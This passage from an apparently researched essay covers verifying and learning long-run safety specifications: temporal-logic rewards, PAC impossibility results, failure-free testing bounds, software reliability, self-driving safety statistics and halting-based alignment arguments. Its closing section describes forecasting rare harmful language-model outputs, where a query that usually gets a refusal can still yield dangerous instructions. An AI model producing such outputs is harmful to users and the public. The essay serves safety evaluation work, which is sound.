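Another kind of repair keeps the formula's meaning and uses a reward that matches the formula once a parameter passes a threshold. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) translates the formula into an automaton that reads the run and passes through an accepting state whenever the run makes the right kind of progress. The agent receives a reward of 1 − γ₁ at each accepting state and discounts what follows by γ₁. At other states it receives no reward and discounts by γ₂, which is closer to 1.

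The formula G F charger means "visit the charger again and again". With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999, a robot that visits the charger for one step, spends 1,000 steps elsewhere, and repeats this forever satisfies the formula and earns a reward of 0.096. A robot that sits at the charger for 50 steps and then leaves forever violates the formula but earns 0.395. Raising γ₂ to 0.999999 lifts the first robot's reward to 0.910 and corrects the ranking. But the γ₂ needed depends on the length of the round trip, which depends on the unknown probabilities.

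Yang and colleagues call such constructions "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives. They prove that Bozkurt and colleagues' objective is continuous and PAC-learnable for any fixed setting of the parameters. The learner is then guaranteed to do well on the reward, which may not agree with the formula. For G safe, the reward is 1 − γ₁^n, the same value as in the fading logics.

Pushing the parameters towards the limit as a precaution can also make learning less stable. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1.

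### Why no discounted reward is exact

A cleverer reward would not remove the need to tune a parameter. This is because, as Alur and colleagues proved in 2021, for some formulas no discounted reward is right under all transition probabilities. The reason is continuity. They give the proof for "eventually" and note that it is easy to adapt to "always". The version for "always" goes roughly as follows.

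An agent chooses once between two actions. Action a1 leads to permanent safety with probability 0.99 and to an immediate accident otherwise. Action a2 leads to a room in which the agent stays forever. If the room is perfectly safe, a2 is the right choice, so a correct reward must value it above a1 by some margin. If the room instead has a small enough nonzero chance of an accident at each step, the accident will almost certainly come so late that discounting makes its effect negligible. The value of a2 then falls by less than the margin, so the reward still favours a2. But an accident is certain to happen eventually, so a2 satisfies the formula with probability 0, while a1 satisfies it with probability 0.99.

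The argument uses only the fact that late events change a discounted value very little, so it applies to any other continuous objective, including the fading logics.

Long-run average reward is not continuous and can match formulas exactly. In 2021, Alur and colleagues gave an exact translation for "always" and "eventually" but left open whether one existed for all of LTL. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that one does if the reward may use a finite memory of what has happened so far. If the reward has no memory, an exact translation is impossible in general. The translation does not restore the PAC guarantee, since average reward lacks one too, but the paper proves that a learner can approach the best policy in the limit. Kazemi and colleagues also prove that average-reward learning converges for certain goals in environments without traps.

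### Learning in the limit

Yang's 2025 thesis gives a general account of such limits, called "limit PAC-learnability". An objective is limit PAC-learnable if a sequence of PAC-learnable objectives approaches it, meaning that the chance of the nth objective's value on a run differing noticeably from the original objective's goes to zero as n grows. For G ¬water, the nth objective is "stay dry for the first n steps". For average reward, the sequence can consist of discounted rewards with discount factors approaching 1.

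Some objectives need two cut-offs. For "Reach the flag and retrace your steps, again and again", one limits how many starting points the learner checks and the other limits how far ahead it looks from each. Yang shows that the approximation works if both cut-offs grow and the second grows faster, for example as n² when the first grows as n.

The learner finds a near-optimal policy for each objective in the sequence in turn. Yang proves that, at some finite n, these policies become near-optimal for the original objective too, assuming the learner chooses from a finite set of deterministic policies, such as all those with a given amount of memory. This approach improves on a fixed discount factor. If λ = 0.999 gives the wrong ranking, more data still leads the learner to the wrong policy, whereas the sequence eventually corrects the error.

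However, the n at which this happens depends on the environment, and the learner does not know it. In the earlier example, the agent has to stay in the good state and has one perfectly safe action and one that fails with probability one in a million per step. For a cut-off of 1,000 steps, always taking the unsafe action succeeds with probability 0.999, so a learner with ε = 0.05 may return that policy. It may do so for any cut-off up to about 51,000 steps, or about 51 million if the chance of failure is one in a billion. At each stage the learner has a valid guarantee for the first n steps. After any finite number of samples, though, it has no guarantee for "always" and cannot tell from its data whether n is large enough for the two objectives to agree.

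## Does a finite horizon make the problem go away?

A learner that tries ever longer cut-offs never finds out which one is long enough. Often, though, the designer knows when the deployment will end. A delivery drone lands within the hour, and an industrial robot is overhauled after a year. If the machine stops at step H, "always safe" seems to mean only "safe for H steps", which, unlike "always safe", is PAC-learnable. On this view the impossibility theorem is a technical artefact, because it concerns endless runs and no machine has them. Jothimurugan and colleagues consider finite-horizon specifications suitable for reaching one or more targets and for bounded safety, and infinite-horizon ones the natural choice for recurring tasks such as repeatedly monitoring an area.

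A deadline also distorts the designer's meaning less than discounting does. In discounted LTL, a late catastrophe barely counts, whereas under "safe for 10,000 steps" a catastrophe at step 10,000 counts as much as one at step 1.

### How a learner handles a finitary formula

Yang and colleagues prove that finitary formulas are learnable by turning each one into an ordinary reward. They compile the formula into a finite automaton that reads a run's labels and reaches an accepting state exactly when the formula holds. For example, the robot's task with a deadline, "reach the flag within 15 steps and stay dry until then", needs an automaton with 17 states. Fifteen track how many labels have been read while the outcome is undecided, one marks success and one marks failure.

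The learner then treats each combination of a tile and an automaton state as a single state. A grid of 100 tiles gives 1,700 states, far fewer than the number of possible 15-step histories, because the automaton tracks only what affects whether the formula is satisfied. The learner receives a reward of 1 when the automaton first reaches its accepting state and nothing otherwise, so a policy's expected total reward equals its satisfaction probability. No reward can arrive after step H, so this is a standard finite-horizon problem, for which PAC algorithms exist.

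The existing algorithm that Yang and colleagues use needs a number of transitions proportional to

SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of combined states and A the number of actions. Since H is part of the formula, the PAC definition treats H⁴ as a constant. It can be a large one. With 10 states, four actions, ε = 0.01 and a horizon of one million steps, the expression comes to about 4 × 10²⁸ transitions. The automaton can also be huge, since in the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

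The tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues gives a simpler translation, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 after H steps if the run satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise. Such a late reward gives the agent little guidance, so designers tend to add shaping rewards, which bring back some of the guesswork the formula was meant to remove.

### Finite traces and bounded "always"

Writing a deadline in plain LTL is clumsy. Yang and colleagues note that "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms. Several languages are more concise. Bounded LTL, for example, attaches time limits to the operators, so a designer can write "always safe for the next H steps". Every Bounded LTL formula is equivalent to a finitary LTL formula.

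LTL on finite traces (LTLf) keeps the syntax of LTL but evaluates formulas on sequences that end. G safe then means "safe at every step up to the last one", but some other formulas change more. G F charger, "visit the charger again and again", requires that at every step the robot is at the charger now or will be later. At the last step there is no later, so the robot must be at the charger then, which also satisfies the requirement at every earlier step. The formula therefore means only "end at the charger". Similarly, F G up, "upright from some moment on", means only "upright at the last step". A designer who wants regular visits on a finite trace has to specify a number, such as "at least one visit in every 500 steps".

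Finite traces make a formula learnable only if the designer also knows how long they can be. Suppose that in the earlier pair of environments an episode ends as soon as the agent enters h or q. Every episode is now finite with probability 1, but its average length is 1/p steps, and p is unknown. The probability of satisfying "eventually h" is the same as before, and the number of samples the learner needs still has no upper bound. The guarantee holds again only if the number of steps has a limit that doesn't depend on p.

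### Why a known deadline helps

The same pair of environments shows what the limit changes. Suppose the agent only has to avoid q for H steps. If it always takes the wrong action, it enters q within that time with probability 1 − (1 − p)^H, which is roughly pH when pH is small. There are two cases:

- If this probability is at most ε, both actions are near-optimal, and the learner can return either.
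- If it is more than ε, then p must be larger than about ε/H, and exits that common will show up in a large enough sample.

The learner therefore needs only enough samples to detect an exit probability of about ε/H. For H = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, about 31,400 samples of the start state are enough, whatever p is. With no time limit, this learner would fail on "never enter q" if the exit probability were one in a billion. Over 1,000 steps, the wrong action adds only a one in a million risk, which is well below ε, so the learner can miss the exit and still meet its target.

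The threshold is the same for "reach h within H steps", but the reason is less reassuring. When p is far below ε/H, even the best policy almost never reaches h in time, so a policy that never reaches h is also near-optimal.

### What a failure-free test rules out

A designer can also use the threshold ε/H to decide how long to test a finished policy. Suppose each step carries the same unknown risk p of a catastrophe, independently of the other steps. The policy then gets through N steps without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). This is below δ whenever p is greater than ln(1/δ)/N, so a failure-free test of N steps rules out any higher per-step risk with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence the limit is about 3/N, meaning that a policy with a higher risk would pass the test less than one time in 20.

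Over a deployment of H steps, a per-step risk p adds up to at most pH. To keep the total below ε, the designer has to rule out per-step risks above ε/H, which requires

N = H ln(1/δ) / ε

failure-free steps. With H = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is about 300 million, or 300 complete deployments one after another without a single failure. At one step a second, a deployment lasts 11.6 days and the test takes nine and a half years.

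The number of full-length episodes does not depend on H, because it equals ln(1/δ)/ε. The table gives it for 95% confidence.

| Tolerated risk over the whole deployment | Failure-free episodes needed | Testing time for a one-year deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 30 years |
| 0.01 | 300 | 300 years |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 3,000 years |
| One in a million | 3 million | 3 million years |

The formula also gives the longest horizon that a test of a given length can cover. A million failure-free steps support a 1% risk limit at 95% confidence for a deployment of only about 3,300 steps. For fixed ε and δ, the horizon is a constant small fraction of the test's length.

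On this view, the data needed grows in proportion to the horizon H, and the impossibility theorem describes the limit as H goes to infinity. No N is large enough for "always safe", but a finite N is enough for "safe for H steps", and whether a designer can collect that much data depends on the application. A program that plays a video game can run a million steps a second in the game itself, so 300 million steps take five minutes, and the artefact view is right in this case. A machine that can only be tested in real time would need many copies or many years to run that many steps.

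A policy must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a 1% risk of failure per episode has about a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, its risk has to be about 0.017% per episode, nearly 60 times lower than the 1% limit.

### "Horizon-free" learning

Some recent results seem to show that learning over a longer horizon need not take more episodes. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed to learn a near-optimal policy must grow as a power of the horizon H. Two years later, Wang and colleagues proved that it need only grow as a power of log H. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) then gave an algorithm for which the number depends only on the numbers of states and actions, ε and δ.

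These results count episodes, each H steps long. In the setup of Li and colleagues, an episode counts as a full one even if the agent stops early. They also note that any algorithm needs a number of individual samples at least proportional to H. So a "horizon-free" learner still needs longer episodes as the horizon grows, just as the failure-free test needs longer deployments for each of its 300, and with an infinite horizon the first episode never ends.

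Removing H even from the number of episodes was hard, because standard analyses pick up a factor of log H in more than one place. One is a sum, for each state and action, of 1/n over all visits, where n is the number of earlier visits. K episodes of H steps can include KH visits, so the sum grows like log(KH). If H is as large as 2^K, this is roughly proportional to K, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, avoid this by exploring first. Their algorithm travels to each state in turn and collects as many samples there as it can. The sum then depends only on the ratio of later visits to initial ones, which has a bound that does not involve H.

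A second source of log H is the number of steps remaining. The best reward an agent can still expect from a state depends on how much time is left, so the learner's estimates must be accurate for H different lists of values, each with one value per state. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, use the fact that when rewards are never negative, these values never rise as time runs out. Suppose there are 10 states and we round each value down to a multiple of 0.01. The 10 rounded values can fall at most 1,000 times in total, so there are at most 1,001 different lists, however large H is. This removes the dependence on H from this source, though their proof needs more careful rounding to get a sharp bound.

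The resulting bounds are still large. For 10 states, four actions and ε = 0.01, and leaving out logarithmic factors and constants:

- The bound of Li and colleagues is at least 10²⁶ episodes, because the number of states appears in the exponent.
- The bound of Zhang and colleagues, S⁹A³/ε², is about 6 × 10¹⁴.
- The bound of Zhou and colleagues, SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε, is also about 6 × 10¹¹, nearly all of it from the second term.
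- The known lower limit for any algorithm, SA/ε², is 400,000.

These are worst-case guarantees, and an algorithm may need far fewer episodes in a given environment. Even the lower limit is well above the 300 episodes of the failure-free test, because learning is harder than checking one policy that never fails. A learner may have to distinguish a policy that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 51% of the time, and the number of trials this takes grows as 1/ε².

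The results also assume that the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1, which suits a satisfaction probability, and, more importantly, that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. A long episode then gives the learner many samples of the same transitions, and a transition too rare to appear in a few long episodes is usually too rare to matter in the next one. If the probabilities can differ from step to step, the learner must estimate H separate sets of them and gets only one sample per episode for each step. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the best possible rate in that case as about SAH³/ε² episodes, which becomes SAH/ε² if we rescale the rewards so that an episode earns at most 1. In the example with a million steps, the minimum rises from 400,000 episodes to 400 billion.

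These algorithms also assume that the reward is never negative and depends on the state and action, not on the step number, which is a particular problem for "always". "Reach the goal within H steps" fits, with a reward of 1 on arrival. "Avoid q for H steps" does not fit directly, because the agent earns its reward only by surviving to the end, so the reward depends on the step number. A second theorem by Li and colleagues avoids this problem by showing that the same number of episodes is enough to estimate the expected reward of every policy at once, each to within ε. If entering q gives a reward of 1, each estimate is of a policy's chance of catastrophe, and the policy with the lowest estimate has a chance within 2ε of the lowest possible.

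### Resets

Running 300 episodes, or 400,000, requires something to return the agent to the start each time. Yang and colleagues let the learner reset the environment, and the simulator in the tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues has a reset function that the learner can call at any time. But a catastrophic transition by definition cannot be undone, so a reset after one requires a fresh copy of the environment. A simulator can provide that copy, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulator. A laboratory can provide one if the damage is limited to a broken robot.

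Knowing the deadline does not solve the problem for an agent that has to learn while it acts, without resets. Such a learner is itself a policy that takes its history into account, so the earlier argument about the two environments applies to it. With q as the water, the agent's chances of entering q in the two environments add up to its chance of leaving the start state within H steps, which is 1 − (1 − p)^H. With p = 0.001 and H = 10,000, this is almost exactly 1, so in at least one environment the agent ends up in the water with a probability of about one half or more. If the agent could freely query a sampler beforehand, 1,609 samples of the start state would bring that down to 10%.

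The sampler lets the learner find out where an exit leads without having to continue from there. The finite-horizon guarantee depends on this as much as on the deadline.

### Tests as long as the deployment

N is a number of steps, but a designer can collect those 300 million steps from many short episodes only if every step carries the same risk. Suppose a fault can occur only after 900,000 steps, because a slow leak has to fill a tank first. A thousand episodes of 300,000 steps add up to 300 million, but none of them could show the fault. This can happen even if the transition probabilities never change, because some states take a long time to reach.

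Full-length episodes avoid this problem because each one is a complete trial of the deployment, so the calculation needs no assumption about how the risk is spread over the steps. The trials must still be independent and match the real deployment. H must also be known when testing starts, and deployments tend to be extended. Suppose a robot is certified to have at most a 1% risk of catastrophe over a million steps, and it runs for 100 such periods, each starting from the same condition. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then as high as 63%. If the robot does not return to its starting condition between periods, the certificate for the first period does not apply to the second.

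The number of copies matters in the same way. If 1,000 copies of a program each run for a million steps, the chance that at least one fails can be up to 1,000 times the risk for a single copy. To keep that chance at 1%, each copy's risk has to stay below 0.001%, and showing that it does takes about 300,000 failure-free episodes instead of 300. Each copy's deployment ends, but the horizon that matters to the public is closer to the total number of steps all the copies take.

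### What happens after step H

Events after a formula's deadline don't affect whether it is satisfied. Under "reach the flag within 15 steps and stay dry until then", a robot that reaches the flag at step 15 and slides into the water at step 16 has fully satisfied the formula. Policies learned for a fixed horizon can change their behaviour at the very end. Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent gets a reward of 1/H for each step it stays in one state and a one-time reward of 1 for leaving for a second state, where it gets nothing more. The best policy stays until the last step and then leaves. It earns 2 − 1/H, almost twice what an agent gets by always doing the same thing in the same state. The switch is harmless here, but a designer who watched only the first H − 1 steps would have had no sign of it.

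In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) similarly argues that limiting an agent's planning to a fixed number of steps makes the analysis decidable "at the cost of strategic blindness to long-term consequences".

A designer can reduce the problem by adding conditions on the final state, such as "at step H, the robot is on a dry tile with its motors off". The formula is still finitary, and it works when the designer knows which final states are harmless. But that depends on what can happen after step H. It is easy to believe that a robot parked on a dry tile will stay harmless, but whether a chemical released early in the run is harmless may depend on a slow reaction that no episode was long enough to show.

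### Systems built to halt

Computability theory, the study of which questions an algorithm can answer, has a parallel argument. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from Rice's theorem, which states that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The paper represents human values as a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs.

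Their remedy is to build only systems that are certain to stop. If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a checker can in principle run all 2^L inputs and have the judge evaluate each output. Running the judge during operation and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default takes less computation. In both cases, limiting the length of the computation makes an otherwise undecidable question answerable in finite time, just as a deadline turns "always safe" into a learnable formula.

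Melo and colleagues also describe how easily the guarantee can be lost. A language model stops after a fixed number of steps, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may never stop. They propose a global counter that ends the run, or a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward. For example, if the reward is at most 1 and the penalty at step t is 0.001 × e^(0.01t), the penalty exceeds the maximum reward after about 690 steps. The counter is the stronger of the two because it stops any agent, while the penalty works only if the agent actually maximises its reward minus the penalty.

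Checking a finite system can again take an impractical amount of computation. An input of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive checking is intractable and suggest designing systems with a time frame nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2^1,000,000, and with about 32 final states that specialists can examine by hand. But at a billion checks a second, 2⁸⁰ checks take 38 million years. Gumbau Mezquita replies that chess is decidable because it has a finite number of positions, about 10⁴⁴, but no computer could examine them all. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle, while certifying a property across all finite systems is undecidable. This second objection matters little to a designer who wants to certify one particular machine, but it matters if the machine can rewrite itself into a different one.

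Melo and colleagues state that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. Another limit is that the judge evaluates only an input and an output, while the harm may happen later in the environment. They use the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house because he cannot make it stop. But a broom that turned on a tap and then halted would also flood the house.

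This also separates the halting problem from the learning problem. Rice's theorem is about programs too complicated to analyse. In the two environments with h and q, we can predict every choice of the policy "always take a1", but we still cannot tell whether it is safe, because that depends on where a1 leads.

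## What can be concluded from never having seen a catastrophe?

A tester who does not know where a1 leads can only try "always take a1" many times and see whether anything goes wrong. On the second reading of the impossibility theorem, trials without a failure cannot establish long-run safety because a rare failure may not have happened yet. The infinite horizon has little to do with this limit.

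Suppose a tester does not know whether a system is perfectly safe or has a catastrophe with probability p in each trial. If p is one in a million, the dangerous system completes 1,000 trials without a catastrophe 99.9% of the time, so a clean record is only very weak evidence that the system is perfectly safe. This reasoning does not depend on any temporal logic formula, reward or learning algorithm, so it applies equally to a neural network that trains on the trials, a statistician who analyses them and an inspector who watches them.

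### The same problem without logic

We can remove both temporal logic and the infinite run from the earlier proof and still get a similar result. An agent makes a single choice between a1 and a2. One is harmless, and the other causes a disaster with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The disaster causes a loss of M, and the learner has to return a choice whose expected loss is within ε of the lowest possible.

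If a disaster has probability p and causes a loss of M, the learner can ignore it when the expected loss, pM, is below ε, so it must detect any p above ε/M. If it samples each action N times and sees no disaster, it can only guess. To keep its chance of failure at δ, N must be about M ln(1/(2δ))/ε. For M = 1,000,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 46 million samples of each action. If the designer cannot put an upper limit on M, no N is large enough.

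Discounted rewards avoid this problem because the PAC definition assumes fixed limits on every reward. If the worst possible loss is 1, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance adds only a millionth to the average loss, and a learner with ε = 0.05 may ignore it. Tiny probabilities matter in an endless run because the event has endlessly many chances to happen. They also matter when the loss is very large or when there are very many copies of the system.

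### Ultra-low failure rates in software

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained agents on temporal logic. Around 1990, some safety-critical systems were required to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour or per cycle of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement led them to ask whether anyone could show that software met it. Under the failure-free bound from the previous section, testing alone would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years.

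In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could quantify the reliability of such software. They examined two apparent shortcuts.

The first is the reliability growth model, which uses a program's debugging history. Testers record the time between failures, fix each fault as it appears, and fit a curve to the lengthening gaps. Butler and Finelli found that these models do not remove the need for excessive testing. If a program failed after 10 hours, then after another 50, then after another 300, it may well run longer next time, but a curve fitted to these gaps is poor evidence that it could run for a billion hours without failing. Each repair may also introduce a new fault.

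The second is fault tolerance, in which separate teams write several versions of the same program. Suppose a system fails only if three versions all fail in the same hour, and each version fails with probability 10⁻³ per hour. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and testing each version takes only 3,000 hours, or about four months. But if all three teams misunderstood a situation that arises in one hour in a million, the system's failure rate is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times too high. Testing for such shared mistakes means looking for joint failures at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which again takes 3 billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, an earlier version of the paper, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level and that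 the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

Littlewood and Strigini's paper, also from 1993, added structural models and arguments from good engineering practice to the list. Combining this evidence raises the reliability that an engineer can justify, but not by enough. Later writers on software reliability agreed. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that have scientific support "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety-related software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

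### Counting miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years.

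A record with no deaths is the best case, since any real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count of x rare events is about 1.96/√x. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars, and safer cars would take longer.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, now runs taxis in several US cities, and reported in September 2026 that they had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. A more detailed breakdown from Waymo covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. For each kind of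 harm, the table compares the breakdown with the number of miles a fleet would have to drive without any such harm to show, at 95% confidence, that it does better than human drivers.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Harm-free miles needed | Waymo, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.91 | 0.8 million | 0.71 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.68 | 1.8 million | 0.30 |
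| Serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million | 0.01 |
| Death (deaths on all US roads, 2013) | 0.0109 | 275 million | No separate figure |

The evidence is strong for the first three rows. Human drivers would have had about 50 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance, and Waymo had about three. A count of three would be unlikely if Waymo's true average over that distance were above nine. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and included only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. This estimate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and it varies by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)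 reports a range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also reports that driverless cars often travel empty, so a crash can injure fewer people.

The last row is less settled. The fleet's 270 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. Humanoid Liability, a website on robot accidents, lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved a driverless car with nobody inside. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million.

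Whether such a death should count is a question about the labelling function. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag, and found that serious mistakes by other drivers caused many of them. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). This run violates "always no fatal crash" but satisfies "always no fatal crash that the Waymo caused".

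In December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, called RAND's estimate of 400 years "silly" on a mailing list for safety specialists. He argued that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND had asked a different question, which was how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing it on the roads in large numbers. Accident statistics show in retrospect that most large airliners have been very safe, but at certification the regulator has to decide whether a new type will be equally safe or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

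Observation has shown that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers do, so the general argument does not apply to harms that happen every few million miles. But most of this evidence was gathered while the cars were carrying the public. Society accepts that risk for car crashes, partly because one crash leaves the rest of the fleet and the city intact. We cannot learn this way about a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

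### Making rare events frequent

If a dangerous situation is rare, testers can create it. Suppose a child runs into the road on one trip in 100,000, and the car fails to stop in one such case in 10,000. The risk is then 10⁻⁹ per trip, and we would need 3 billion ordinary trips without a failure to show that it is no higher. Testers can stage the situation in every trial, in a simulator or on a test track. After 30,000 staged trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the car fails at most one time in 10,000. Multiplying by the frequency of the situation gives a risk of at most 10⁻⁹ per trip, with 100,000 times fewer trials.

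This works only if the tester knows how often children run into the road and if the staged child is realistic. It also requires a complete list of dangerous situations, because the total risk includes the risk from situations nobody has thought of. The only statistical evidence about unlisted situations is how rarely they have turned up. If 100 million logged trips contained none, we can say with 95% confidence that they happen on fewer than about 3 trips in 100 million. If the car might fail in every one of them, the risk could still be 30 times the target.

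Another technique, called splitting or subset simulation, needs no list but does need a measure of how close each run came to disaster. For a drone, this could be its distance from the nearest obstacle. The tester simulates 1,000 flights, keeps the 100 that came closest, and restarts from those to generate 1,000 new flights, all at least as dangerous as the least dangerous of the 100. Each time the tester repeats this, the probability falls by a factor of ten. After six rounds, the flights are of a kind that happens one time in a million, and the tester has simulated about 6,000 flights in total instead of several million.

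Splitting fails when disasters happen without warning. In the environment with h and q, the agent is in the start state at one step and in the water at the next. No run in which it stays dry is closer to disaster than any other, so splitting has no basis for selecting among them. A real catastrophe can also happen this way, for example if a component works until it receives an untested combination of inputs.

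### The chance that there is no fault at all

The failure-free bound assumes the tester knows nothing beforehand. Strigini calls this unrealistic for cars, because nobody would develop one without many precautions that give some confidence before the first mile. In Bayesian inference, the assessor can use that confidence to assign probabilities to the possible failure rates, then update them as evidence comes in. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the system's actual probability of failing, which is generally unknown, from the probabilities that express the assessor's confidence about it.

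If the assessor is certain that p is above zero, however small, then the probability of surviving forever is zero. But some systems may have no fault at all. A short program with a correct proof cannot fail in the ways the proof covers, and a machine may have no reachable state in which it does harm. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo worked out what follows if this possibility has a probability θ greater than zero. The chance that the system never fails is then at least θ, and failure-free operation can only raise that chance.

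For example, let θ = 0.9, and suppose that a faulty system would fail one time in 1,000. After 5,000 clean trials, the probability that there is no fault rises from 90% to 99.93%, because a faulty system would pass all of them less than 1% of the time. If a faulty system would instead fail one time in a million, the same 5,000 trials raise the probability only from 90% to 90.04%.

Since the assessor does not know how often a fault would show up, a cautious version of the method assumes the worst. This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. For a given θ, a test of N trials and a future of m trials, it looks for the failure rate p that makes the chance of a clean future as low as possible:

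chance of no failure in the next m trials = (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(N+m)) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^N).

The worst p is large enough to pose a risk over the next m trials but small enough that the first N could plausibly have passed without a catastrophe. The table gives the resulting guarantee after one million trials without a catastrophe, for three values of θ.

| Future trials | θ = 50% | θ = 90% | θ = 99% |
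|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 1 million | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 10 million | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 million | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| No limit | 50% | 90% | 99% |

If the future is much shorter than the test, confidence comes mostly from the clean record, and even an assessor who began with θ = 50% can be fairly confident. As the future grows much longer than the test, the guarantee falls back to θ, as if the million trials had not happened. The guarantee for "always safe" depends entirely on the prior.

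Strigini does not dispute this. He writes that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". In the 1993 aviation example, with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, operating the aircraft before certification added almost nothing to what engineers had already claimed.

The Bayesian method therefore does not contradict the impossibility theorem. A PAC guarantee has to hold in every environment, including ones the assessor thinks unlikely, whereas a Bayesian guarantee holds on average, with each environment weighted by how likely the assessor thinks it is. That is a reasonable goal, and θ = 0.99 may be defensible for a small, simple controller that engineers have proved correct, but it is much harder to defend for a policy that a neural network learned in an environment nobody fully understands. A statistician could estimate θ from similar systems, but would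 have to know which of them will never fail, and no finite record can show that.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language model developers have a version of the same problem. They test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test which harmful behaviours would first appear at larger scale.

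Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, not just whether it did. A language model chooses its words at random from a probability distribution, so a query that produces a refusal might still produce dangerous instructions one time in 100,000. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they can often calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the harmful answer to appear.

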